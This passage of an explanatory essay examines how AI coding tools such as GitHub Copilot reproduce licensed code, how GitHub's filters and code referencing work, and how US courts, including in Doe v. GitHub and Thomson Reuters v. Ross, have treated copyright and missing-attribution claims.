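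The 2022 figure comes from GitHub's Copilot FAQ, as quoted that year by DevClass, a news site for developers. Its minimum of 150 characters, often four or five lines of code, is somewhat shorter than Ziegler's 60 words, and its rate is about ten times as high. Changes in Copilot between 2021 and 2022 may explain part of that gap, but a shorter minimum can only add matches. Most of the added matches are commonplace code, because there are fewer sensible ways to write a short passage than a long one.

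A long minimum match length has the opposite fault, because a few small changes can hide a copy. Suppose a tool reproduces a long file but changes every 50th token. No stretch of 60 tokens survives intact, so a 60-token rule finds nothing. About 76 per cent of 12-token windows still match, because each changed token spoils only the 12 windows that contain it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) counted only exact matches and acknowledges that this probably underestimates memorization for the same reason.

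These rules provide little information about the shortest snippets. Snippet A, the declaration of Java's `max` method, is 35 characters long and has 11 words by Ziegler's count, so it falls below every minimum in the table. Snippet B, the nine lines of rangeCheck, is probably long enough to meet them.

Copying can also leave almost no matching text. Meeus and colleagues had an AI agent run each original function and the model's version on the same inputs and compare the results. In up to 3.4 per cent of cases, the late copy of the model reproduced the function's behaviour in different words and the earlier copy did not. Text matching would have missed more than 90 per cent of the functions this test flagged. In one example, a model reproduced the values a programmer had assigned to particular cities, in completely restructured code. This matters a great deal to an owner of secret business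 rules, but less in copyright, which doesn't protect the idea behind a function.

### Snippet C: the Quake III square root

In July 2021, soon after GitHub announced Copilot, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher was trying out the tool when it produced a function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. The function, Snippet C, is about twenty lines of C. It quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number by treating the bits of a decimal number as a whole number and subtracting them from an odd-looking constant. Games do this calculation constantly, for example to work out how light falls on a surface. Wired's *GitHub's Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021) reports that the code is infamous among programmers, partly because one of the original coders wrote a profane comment beside the strangest line.

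The game's source code is under version 2.0 of the GPL (DeVault, 2021, *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*). Anyone can reuse the code, but a person who distributes a program containing it must release that program under the same licence. Copilot's output left out the GPL notice and added a wrong one. According to DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, the output credited a V. Petkov, who hadn't written the function, and came with much weaker licence terms. A reader commenting on LWN's *DeVault* (2022) identified these as a BSD licence, which requires little more than credit, and added that the output also included the code's profane comment.

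The copying is beyond doubt, but the case is little evidence of how often it happens. DeVault, who runs a GitHub competitor, acknowledges that someone deliberately provoked the output by including `float Q_`, the distinctive start of the function's first line, in the prompt. The function is also so famous that many projects contain it. He argues that an unlucky plain-English description could have the same effect by accident.

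### Snippet D: the sparse-matrix transpose

An example from 2022 comes closer to that. Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, writes software for sparse matrices, which are large tables of numbers that are nearly all zero. Programs save space by storing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. Transposing such a table, which turns its rows into columns, is awkward because the stored entries have to be reordered. Davis's function counts the entries in each row, uses the totals to work out where each row will start in the new table, and then places the entries one at a time.

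This function, Snippet D, takes up 23 of the 28 lines in *cs_transpose.c*, which Davis publishes under version 2.1 or later of the LGPL. The LGPL is less restrictive than the GPL. It allows other software to use a library on almost any terms but requires people who distribute the library's own code to keep it under the LGPL.

Davis typed the comment `//sparse matrix transpose` into a C++ file, and Copilot's top suggestion closely matched his function. It included his comment about placing entry A(i,j) as entry C(j,i), but not his name or the licence. DevClass reported that another developer got similar results, so Copilot wasn't simply responding to Davis's own files. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) compares his code with Copilot's and finds a "striking resemblance". Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, called the code "similar, but different",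 though he conceded that the problem was hard.

The method itself is well known, and another programmer might use it too. The match in the wording of the comments is much harder to put down to chance. And Davis's prompt was only three ordinary words, which somebody who had never heard of him could easily type. (The programmers who sued GitHub over Copilot later that year offered examples of their own.)

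In the current version of Davis's file, his name and the licence appear at the top, above the function. The notice is missing from the output because a model given a description of the function predicts the function, and nothing in the request makes a copyright notice a likely next token. When a model does add a notice, it predicts what a notice usually looks like, which would explain why Snippet C names the wrong author.

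### Filters and source references

Copilot offered Davis Snippet D even though he had set it to block suggestions that matched public code. GitHub introduced that setting in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the setting at first blocked matches of 150 characters or more, ignoring differences in spacing.

Copilot's filter for public code is optional and runs after the model has written a suggestion. According to GitHub's current documentation, most Copilot products compare the suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub. If they find a match or near match, the user doesn't see the suggestion.

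The company also says that the model always synthesises its suggestions and never pastes them from a repository. This describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't help the owner of Snippet C, whose function the model still reproduced.

GitHub lists several limits of the search:

- It covers only public repositories on GitHub.com, so it misses private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.
- GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the newest code may be absent.
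- Code may also be absent if its owner deleted the repository before GitHub built the index.

The filter can also miss code that has small edits. It most likely let Snippet D through because the suggestion differed from the original, which is the reason Graveley gave. Snippet D is far longer than 150 characters and was on GitHub, so its length and location don't explain the miss. GitHub doesn't publish how close a near match must be for the filter to block it.

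A user who allows matching suggestions gets information about them instead. GitHub (2023) launched this feature, code referencing, as a private test in August 2023. It now works as follows in a code editor:

1. The programmer accepts a suggestion.
2. Copilot checks it against the index.
3. If it finds a match, it writes an entry in a log, with the web address of each matching file and the name of its licence, if it found one.
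4. The programmer opens the log, decides whether to credit the source, and removes the code if she can't accept the licence.

Copilot's record of a match with existing code is easy to miss because it appears only after users accept a suggestion, in a log they have to open themselves. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that users have altered. In Copilot's chat window, a link to the matches appears with the answer, which is much harder to overlook. GitHub tells users to expect few references, because matches typically occur in under one per cent of suggestions.

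A reference also doesn't identify where the model got the code. GitHub suggests testing the feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces some numbers with words. One sample log lists two matching files, one under the GPL and one with no licence that Copilot could find. Another lists an unknown licence and the MIT licence, which requires little beyond keeping the notice. Thousands of students have written nearly the same few lines, and probably none of them can own the code. A programmer who took the first log literally might think she had to release her whole product under the GPL.

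Researchers have also built tools, including *CodeGenLink* (2025), which looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code. These tools help with code from any model, but they have the same difficulty with commonplace passages.

### Coding agents

Copilot's filter cannot block matching code from its coding agent, where copying could be most extensive. The agent works in the background on a task that a developer assigns to it, and may change many files before anybody reads the result. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), published in February, says that the agent flags matches with public code in its session log and links to the source, but does not support the Block setting. A company that has told Copilot to block matching code will therefore still receive any that the agent produces, with a note in the log.

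The filter doesn't cover other products consistently. GitHub warns that not all of its policies apply to every version of Copilot, and Copilot subscribers can switch on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation that relies on the filter has to check whether it covers each product.

Agents can also copy code they haven't memorized. Ding and colleagues cut off internet access so that their agents couldn't download the original project. In real use, Copilot's agent has internet access, so it can read someone else's code on a web page and write the same lines into a customer's project. The session log may then be the only evidence of whether the code came from a web page or from the model.

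## Who is liable for a copied snippet, and the Copilot lawsuit

Suppose a programmer types Tim Davis's three-word comment, accepts the sparse-matrix function that Copilot offers, and her employer sells the finished app. The app now contains Davis's code without his name or licence. Davis could sue the employer, the programmer or GitHub, and his case against each is different.

The case against the employer is the simplest. Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work and distribute copies, and a company that builds an app containing the function and sends it to customers does both. Good faith is not a defence here, just as it wasn't for Google over rangeCheck. The programmer also made a copy when she saved the function in her files, but Davis would gain little by suing an employee whose employer can pay. GitHub's liability is much less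 certain, because its tool generated the suggestion but GitHub didn't request it or put it in a product.

### Copying code that nobody has seen

Independent creation defeats a copyright claim. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", and by some magic composed it anew, would be its author. Copyright owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work (access) and that the similarities are too close to be chance. The uneven spacing in rangeCheck was evidence of such similarity.

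The programmer in the example has never seen Davis's file, but she isn't an independent creator, because she didn't create the function. If the model memorized the function from Davis's file, her app contains a copy of his code made by way of the training data and the model, and indirect copying still counts. Copying from human memory can also infringe. In 1976 a federal judge in New York held George Harrison liable because "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", although the judge accepted that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. A court would probably be no more lenient when the copying passes through a model.

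Matching text might still be a coincidence. The before-and-after comparison that Meeus and colleagues used would be good evidence in court, but the vendor holds the saved copies of the model and the training data, so a programmer trying to prove independent creation may depend on records she can't see. The copyright owner can prove access more easily, at least for code in a public repository that the vendor admits using.

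AI tools can also undermine the "clean room", a precaution companies take when they reimplement a product. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. If someone on the second team uses a tool that trained on the original, the company can no longer say that none of the original code reached that team.

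### Who made the copy

Under the volitional conduct requirement, courts hold a defendant directly liable only for copying it caused. The rule began in 1995, when a federal judge in California held that an internet access provider had not infringed merely because its system automatically copied a user's posts. In 2008 the Second Circuit applied it to a cable company's remote video recorder, holding that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though the company's own machines stored it. The Ninth Circuit looks for evidence that the defendant selected the material, instigated the copying, or controlled it in some way beyond the general operation of its system.

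This rule is hard to apply to a coding tool. A copy shop's customer chooses a page and knows what she is copying, but a programmer who asks for a matrix transpose chooses only a task, and a model that the provider trained produces the text. That makes the provider seem more like the one doing the copying. The provider can respond that the process is automatic and that nobody on its staff picked Davis's function. This argument is stronger when the prompt points to a particular source, as `float Q_` did for the Quake III routine, because the user then came close to selecting the text.

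In its defence against music publishers, Anthropic argues that the people who prompt its model, not the company, supply the volitional conduct behind any song lyrics in the output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). This defence has a commercial drawback for a vendor of coding tools, since it amounts to saying that its customers are the infringers.

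### Responsibility for users after Cox v. Sony

If the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the AI tool's provider responsible for helping. The Supreme Court made that much harder in March 2026, in a case against Cox, an internet provider. Record companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve customers they had repeatedly reported for pirating music. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024 but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy.

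The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *Google v. Oracle*, wrote that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. An owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. Continuing to serve customers known to infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law more than the case required.

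Copilot is clearly not tailored to infringement, since most of its output doesn't closely match anyone's code. A copyright owner would need evidence that GitHub encouraged infringement, such as an advertisement offering Copilot as a way to get GPL code without complying with the GPL. Showing that GitHub knew Copilot sometimes repeats public code and left the filter optional would probably not be enough.

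Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) describes the *Cox* decision as preserving the legal environment in which code hosts and package managers operate. That is right for GitHub as a host, where users choose the files they upload, but the decision helps GitHub much less as the operator of Copilot. Cox carried data that its customers had selected, while Copilot composes the text, so a copyright owner can argue that GitHub, rather than the user, made the copy. Because *Cox* rules out most claims of indirect liability, the unsettled law on volitional conduct becomes more important.

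The decision also left the law on vicarious liability unchanged. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. The same reasoning could apply to a coding tool sold for a flat fee, though a vendor that already runs a matching filter can stop copying more easily than an internet provider can.

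### What a snippet is worth in court

Most owners of a copied snippet would lose money by suing. The owner of an American work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that the Office must have acted on the application, not just received it. Few open-source developers register anything. Foreign works are exempt from this rule but not from section 412, which denies statutory damages and legal fees if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication.

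An owner who missed that deadline can recover only her actual losses and any profits the copier made from the copying. For Davis's 23 lines in a commercial app, that might be the price of a modest licence, which is far less than a lawyer would cost.

If the copyright was registered in time, statutory damages can reach $30,000 for each work infringed, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because damages are awarded per work, copying a snippet from a large registered program can lead to as large an award as copying the whole program. Ignoring a warning could make the copying wilful. If the programmer's Copilot log had linked the function to Davis's repository and named the LGPL, and the company had shipped the function anyway, Davis could use the log at trial as evidence that the copying was wilful.

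An innocent copier can ask the court to go below the usual $750 minimum, to as little as $200. Section 401 rules out this reduction for a defendant who had access to published copies carrying a copyright notice. The programmer received the function without a notice, but Davis would argue that she had access through a tool trained on copies that carried one. If a court accepted that argument, the link through the tool that proves copying would also defeat her claim of innocence.

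Since 2022 an owner has also been able to use the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office. The Board can award statutory damages of up to $7,500 per work even if the owner registered the work late. The other side can opt out, in which case the owner would have to sue in court.

Vendors have reduced the risk further by promising to defend customers. In September 2023, Microsoft announced its Copilot Copyright Commitment, promising to defend commercial customers and pay any judgment or settlement if they had used the product's built-in filters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made similar promises to business customers. These promises usually exclude people on free or personal plans. Because the promises are conditional, a company that uses GitHub's coding agent, which can't block matching code, has to check whether its indemnity still applies.

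An indemnity doesn't stop the code's owner from suing the customer and asking a court to halt distribution. But it means that Microsoft's lawyers may defend a small company. Together with low damages, this makes a lawsuit over a single snippet unattractive. The programmers who sued over Copilot found a claim that avoided most of these obstacles.

### A lawsuit without a copyright infringement claim

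In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, whose Codex model was the basis of Copilot. They wanted to represent everyone with licensed code in GitHub's public repositories. Their main claim was under section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) to protect copyright management information (CMI), such as author names, copyright notices and licence terms. They did not sue for copyright infringement.

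Section 1202(b) prohibits removing or altering copyright management information, and distributing works while knowing that it has been removed. The defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will enable or hide an infringement. Courts have generally not required copyright registration for these claims, and statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation rather than each work. The plaintiffs estimated in their complaint that if each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one suggestion missing the author, notice and licence, each user would account for three violations, making 3.6 million in total and at least $9 billion in damages.

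Fair use was also not directly at issue, because section 107 excuses "infringement of copyright" and the programmers had not alleged any. The defendants could perhaps have raised it indirectly, by arguing that if the copying was fair use, there was no infringement for a missing notice to enable or hide, but the case never reached that question.

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court for the Northern District of California narrowed the case in 2023. According to his 2024 order, he kept the contract claim and the main claims under section 1202(b), and dismissed many others, including fraud, unfair competition and negligence. The programmers couldn't seek damages because they hadn't shown that Copilot had ever reproduced their own code, but they could ask for an injunction because there was a substantial risk that it would. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into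 How Courts View AI* (2024) highlights this distinction. The programmers then amended their complaint to add examples in which, they said, Copilot had produced essentially verbatim copies of their code.

### Identicality

In January 2024 Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims because the programmers' own description of much of Copilot's output was that it modified the original. He followed earlier trial-court decisions that require the copy without the CMI to be identical to the original, which lawyers call the identicality requirement. In one, the judge dismissed a claim over engraved jewellery because the rival's rings were similar to the plaintiff's but not the same.

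When the programmers tried again, citing a study of memorization, Tigar answered that the study had found that Copilot rarely reproduces training code unless the prompt contains long passages resembling it. In June 2024 he dismissed the claims for good. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) notes that he then certified the question for immediate appeal so that the parties wouldn't have to wait for the contract claims to finish. *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the appeal in December 2024.

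The rule exists because someone who writes a similar work has not removed a notice from anything. Without some limit, every dispute over similar works could become a DMCA case, with damages multiplied by the number of copies. The programmers replied that the word "identical" doesn't appear in section 1202(b), and that neither the rest of the statute nor its purpose supports adding it. They also pointed out, reasonably, that under the rule a copier who deletes the author's name and renames one variable is safer than one who only deletes the name.

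Publishers' groups and the Authors Guild supported the programmers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and technology trade associations supported the defendants. Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit group that promotes wide access to authors' work, took a position between the two, arguing that the section covers removal when someone makes an exact copy or copies a large excerpt, but not when they make a new adaptation. Under that reading, the section could cover a 23-line function copied whole from a 28-line file, even though the function is short. At the argument on 11 February 2026, the judges questioned how to draw the lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026).

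### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* for a three-judge panel, which ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. By then only three claims remained, one under the DMCA and two for breach of contract, and only the DMCA claim was on appeal.

The panel first held that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. It then agreed with Tigar that they had no claim, but it relied on the word "remove" rather than on how close the match is. By the programmers' own account, Copilot predicts the most likely completion of a prompt. It doesn't take a file and delete the header. Miller concluded that Copilot creates "new works that never contained that information", so it removes nothing from a copy of the original.

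This is an odd use of "new", since a word-for-word copy of somebody's function contains no new expression. The reasoning works best if "new" refers to the copy, which Copilot writes without a notice from the start, and not to the code it contains. The same reasoning seems to cover a person who retypes a function from memory and leaves out the author's name. She may well have infringed the copyright, but she hasn't removed a notice from an existing copy.

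Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the panel's refusal to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims". The same concern lay behind the identicality rule, but the panel's test can lead to different results. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a comment by a trade association that had filed a brief for the defendants, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed CMI. An identical copy is therefore not enough to prove a claim, though a plaintiff may still win without one.

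The difference matters for coding agents. Suppose an agent with internet access downloads Davis's file, deletes the lines with his name and licence, renames two variables and saves the rest in a customer's project. The result isn't identical to the original, so the claim would probably fail under Tigar's rule. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the removal could count because the agent took the notice off an existing copy. Davis would still have to prove that a person or company had the required intent and knowledge, which would be difficult if nobody had watched the agent do it.

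The programmers also argued that the companies stripped the notices from the code before using it for training, which would be removal in the ordinary sense. The panel held that they had forfeited this theory by not raising it properly, and said that their "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Other plaintiffs can still raise it. In New York in 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff let the news site The Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI, based on allegations that the software OpenAI used to collect articles left out authors' names and copyright notices.

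The title of CCIA's comment goes too far in crediting the court with saving AI training. The panel did not decide whether training on open-source code infringes copyright or whether it is fair use. The EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) more accurately describes the decision as stopping an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Karen Sandler, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces open-source licences, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is easy to read too much into, and noted that the court had acknowledged that generating code may itself be infringement.

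The decision binds trial courts in California, where many AI companies are based. Anthropic cited it the next day in the music publishers' case. Courts elsewhere may disagree. The programmers had 14 days to request a rehearing, unless the court extended the time. They can petition the Supreme Court until 15 December 2026, or later if a rehearing request postponed the deadline.

### Why fair use may not answer a broken licence

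The two contract claims are still before Tigar. One concerns the open-source licences, and in the other the plaintiffs accuse GitHub of breaking its own policies by selling users' code through Copilot. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, told Vaughan-Nichols that the appeal had not settled whether the companies honoured the licences. He said nearly all such licences require people to keep the copyright notice and attribution.

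Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that prohibited reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works), even though copyright law might have excused the same conduct as fair use. If GitHub had promised to keep a programmer's notice on her code, a ruling that Copilot's copying was fair use would not release GitHub from that promise.

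It isn't obvious that GitHub made such a promise, though. Open-source licences mostly give permission on conditions, and under version 2 of the GPL, nobody is required to accept the licence. Someone whose copying is fair use doesn't need permission and can argue that she never accepted the licence. Courts then look at how the copier behaved. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let a contract claim under the GPL go ahead against a company that had used GPL-licensed code and publicly stated that it did so under that licence. GitHub can also argue that its rights come from the terms of service that users accept when they upload code. The programmers respond that those terms don't let GitHub sell the code.

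Another obstacle is section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright. A claim based on a promise not to copy may be overridden for this reason. A claim based on a promise to do something more, such as publish source code, is safer. In 2022 a federal judge relied on that difference when she sent a GPL contract suit against the television maker Vizio back to state court. An attribution promise falls somewhere between the two, because it requires a positive act but only from someone who copies.

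Owners can also treat a breach of the licence as infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model railway software, the Federal Circuit held that a licence's attribution terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so a company that ignored them had no permission. The court also recognised that credit has economic value even when the code is free. Treating the breach as infringement gives the owner copyright remedies, which are usually better than contract damages for free code, but it also lets the copier argue fair use.

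The programmer who accepted Davis's function from Copilot is in a simpler position than GitHub. She had never seen the LGPL notice and could hardly have agreed to it, so Davis could sue her or her employer only for infringement, and they could plead fair use. Google's talks with Sun likewise produced no contract that Oracle could enforce over the Java declarations. The programmer's position is less clear if a reference in her log named the licence and she kept the code.

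## How courts in AI cases have used Google v. Oracle

No court decision addresses whether AI output, such as a function that Copilot writes for a programmer, is fair use. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* concerned missing notices. Most of the other AI rulings concern companies' copying of works to train models. Generating output is a separate act, so a judge can find that the training was fair use and the output was not, or the reverse.

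*Google v. Oracle* doesn't fit either stage neatly, because Google's engineers chose the lines they wanted and put them in a product themselves, without a model. Lawyers on both sides have still drawn on the decision, mainly on Justice Breyer's discussion of functional code and of why Google needed those lines. The table shows where the four most important cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Works copied | Copied text shown to users? | Fair use for training |
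|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | 2,243 summaries of points of law | No | No |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Authors did not allege it | Yes, but not for a library of pirated copies |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Thirteen authors' books | About 50 words at most | Yes, on the evidence presented |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Lyrics of 499 songs | Publishers say so | Undecided |

### Ross and the software cases

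Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence was a startup that built a product to answer legal questions typed in plain English. The product searched about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright, and returned passages from them.

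Ross trained its software on examples of which passages answer which legal questions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters rated from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from Westlaw headnotes. For example, a drafter might turn the headnote "The time to sue runs from the day the patient learns of the injury" into the question "Does the time to sue run from the day the patient learns of the injury?" The drafter would usually rate the passage Westlaw had linked to that headnote as "great". Ross then converted the memos into training data. Its customers saw passages from opinions but never the headnotes.

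Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as the trial judge, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide fair use. He thought that if Ross's software had only studied language patterns in the headnotes, the copying might resemble that in the software cases, where courts found it fair to copy a rival's program as a step toward making something new. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*).

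Ross had relied on *Sega*, *Google v. Oracle* and *Sony v. Connectix*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000 about software that ran PlayStation games on other computers. Bibas set all three aside for two reasons. First, they concerned computer code, and he quoted Breyer's point that programs, unlike books and films, almost always serve functional purposes. Second, the copying in those cases had been necessary for competitors to innovate. Sega's rivals could reach the unprotected ideas in its program only by copying the program. Ross had no such need, because anyone can read a court's opinion and write a question about it.

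Google could also have managed without Sun's lines, but only those lines would let Java programmers use the commands they already knew. Ross had no such reason to copy Westlaw's headnotes, because nobody had spent years memorizing them and Ross's customers had no use for their wording. Bibas's second reason therefore holds up, although it oversimplifies *Google v. Oracle*.

Only one of his two reasons for setting *Google v. Oracle* aside could apply when the copied work is a code snippet. A court could not say that the snippet isn't code, but it could still ask whether the copier needed those lines. A person who accepted them from a coding tool would have to show that need, which Ross could not do for the material it copied.

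Bibas also rejected the merger defense because there are many ways to state a point of law. On fair use, he found that the second factor favored Ross because the headnotes were not very creative. The third did too, because he thought the amount that mattered was what Ross had made available to the public, and that included no headnotes. He found that the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters because Ross had copied to build a competitor and the copying harmed a potential market for headnotes as AI training data. Like Breyer, Bibas considered public benefit, but he found none that helped Ross, because the opinions themselves are free and the public has no right to Thomson Reuters' analysis of them.

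In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) notes that Bibas repeated the line from *Harper & Row* that market harm is "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". Sag calls this an error because the Supreme Court later avoided ranking the four factors in *Campbell*, *Google v. Oracle* and *Warhol*. He is right about the Supreme Court's approach, but the error may not have changed the result. Ross also lost the first factor, and a direct competitor with an unconvincing purpose has a weak fair use defense however the factors are weighted.

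### The Third Circuit's "ordinary copyright case"

Bibas allowed an immediate appeal on whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), with library groups and the Internet Archive, relied on *Google v. Oracle* in an appeal brief supporting Ross.

At the argument in June 2026, the judges repeatedly asked how Ross's use could be transformative if its product served the same purpose as Westlaw. Ross conceded that to a user the two were the same "at some level", according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided in April. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes and had republished, word for word, private technical standards that legislatures had written into those codes. The court thought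 this was probably fair use because UpCodes' purpose was to tell people what the law is.

*UpCodes* was a poor fit for Ross because nobody had to comply with a headnote. A builder who has to comply with a standard needs its exact text, because the text is the law. Google's position was similar, since programs written in Java worked only with Sun's exact names.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on both questions, in the first federal appeals court decision on fair use in AI training. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose. It had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms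 had switched.

Montgomery-Reeves introduced the point about old principles and new technology with a quotation from *Whelan v. Jaslow*, a 1986 Third Circuit decision that gave the structure of computer programs unusually broad protection. The Second Circuit rejected *Whelan*'s test in *Altai* six years later. The quotation in the introduction does not decide any issue, but it fits the Third Circuit's long history of being friendlier to owners of functional works than the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Sega*.

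The facts she recounts also bear on whether the drafters needed to use the headnotes. They used them because the headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame questions. In 2018, the Federal Circuit had also described Google's motive as convenience, before the Supreme Court took a broader view of that motive.

Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes. Because it was already using the material in the way Ross called transformative, a new purpose is harder to find in Ross's use. Sun, by contrast, had never built a successful smartphone platform with its declarations.

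Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a set of case summaries, lists the panel's grounds as the highly commercial use, its minimal transformative purpose, the substantial copying, and harm to the value of the headnotes and to potential markets for them. The panel differed from Bibas on the amount copied, which he had counted in Ross's favour because no headnote reached the public. If substantial copying weighs against a company whose output contains none of the copied text, keeping that text out of the output is a weaker defence in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware than AI companies had hoped.

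### Merger and the length of a headnote

Headnotes are a useful comparison for code snippets because both are short. Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes under 800 characters where possible, roughly the length of a twenty-line function. Bibas had held that each headnote is a copyrightable work in its own right, comparing the editor to a sculptor who makes something original by choosing which marble to cut away.

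Authors Alliance, which had supported a narrow reading of copyright in the Copilot appeal, criticized this result. In the subtitle of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it accuses the court of getting merger wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use". The court's own description of an editor's job gives that criticism some force. The court says that accuracy is paramount, that a headnote should contain only the essential facts, and that editors generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing. An editor who does all this has few sensible sentences to choose from, and the fewer there are, the closer a copyright in one of them comes to a copyright in the point of law.

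Even if a paragraph of an opinion can be summarised in only a few ways, two good editors would often summarise it differently, and they would first have to decide that it deserved a headnote. Bibas granted Thomson Reuters judgment on 2,243 of a batch of 2,830 headnotes. For each of those, the memo question closely resembled the headnote and differed so much from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The same three-way comparison is sensible for code. If a snippet matches the plaintiff's routine but not the textbook version that both could have started from, the match probably includes something the plaintiff added.

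The Third Circuit's result is nonetheless discouraging for a defendant who copied a function. A rule of law determines what a headnote has to convey, much as a specification determines what a function has to do. If an accurate summary leaves enough room for protected expression, so do most functions longer than a few lines. Simple functions such as bounds checks and temperature conversions would still be good candidates for merger.

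### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) makes a fair point about market harm. If a potential market for training data counts, the owner of any large collection can argue that an AI company should have paid for it.

But Ross's software was not generative. It could only return passages from existing opinions, as Montgomery-Reeves noted, and Bibas had stressed that only non-generative AI was before him. A company that trains a general model can argue that its product does many things the training works do not do. It is less clear that a company can argue this about a coding tool trained on code, since the tool also produces code.

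Some news coverage overstates the ruling. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports it as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the court relied on market harm together with direct competition and a purpose close to the owner's.

In September 2026 Ross cited a Justice Department statement about AI in its defence. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports the publisher's reply that the statement didn't support Ross. The panel ruled against Ross within weeks. The government's opinion about fair use doesn't bind a court in a private lawsuit, though the Supreme Court often asks for it when deciding whether to take a case.

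Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross's lawyers said they would go to the Supreme Court (Faisal 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). They have 90 days to file. If the justices take the case, they will have to explain how much of *Google v. Oracle* applies outside software, which neither Breyer nor Sotomayor fully did.

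### Bartz: training as a new purpose

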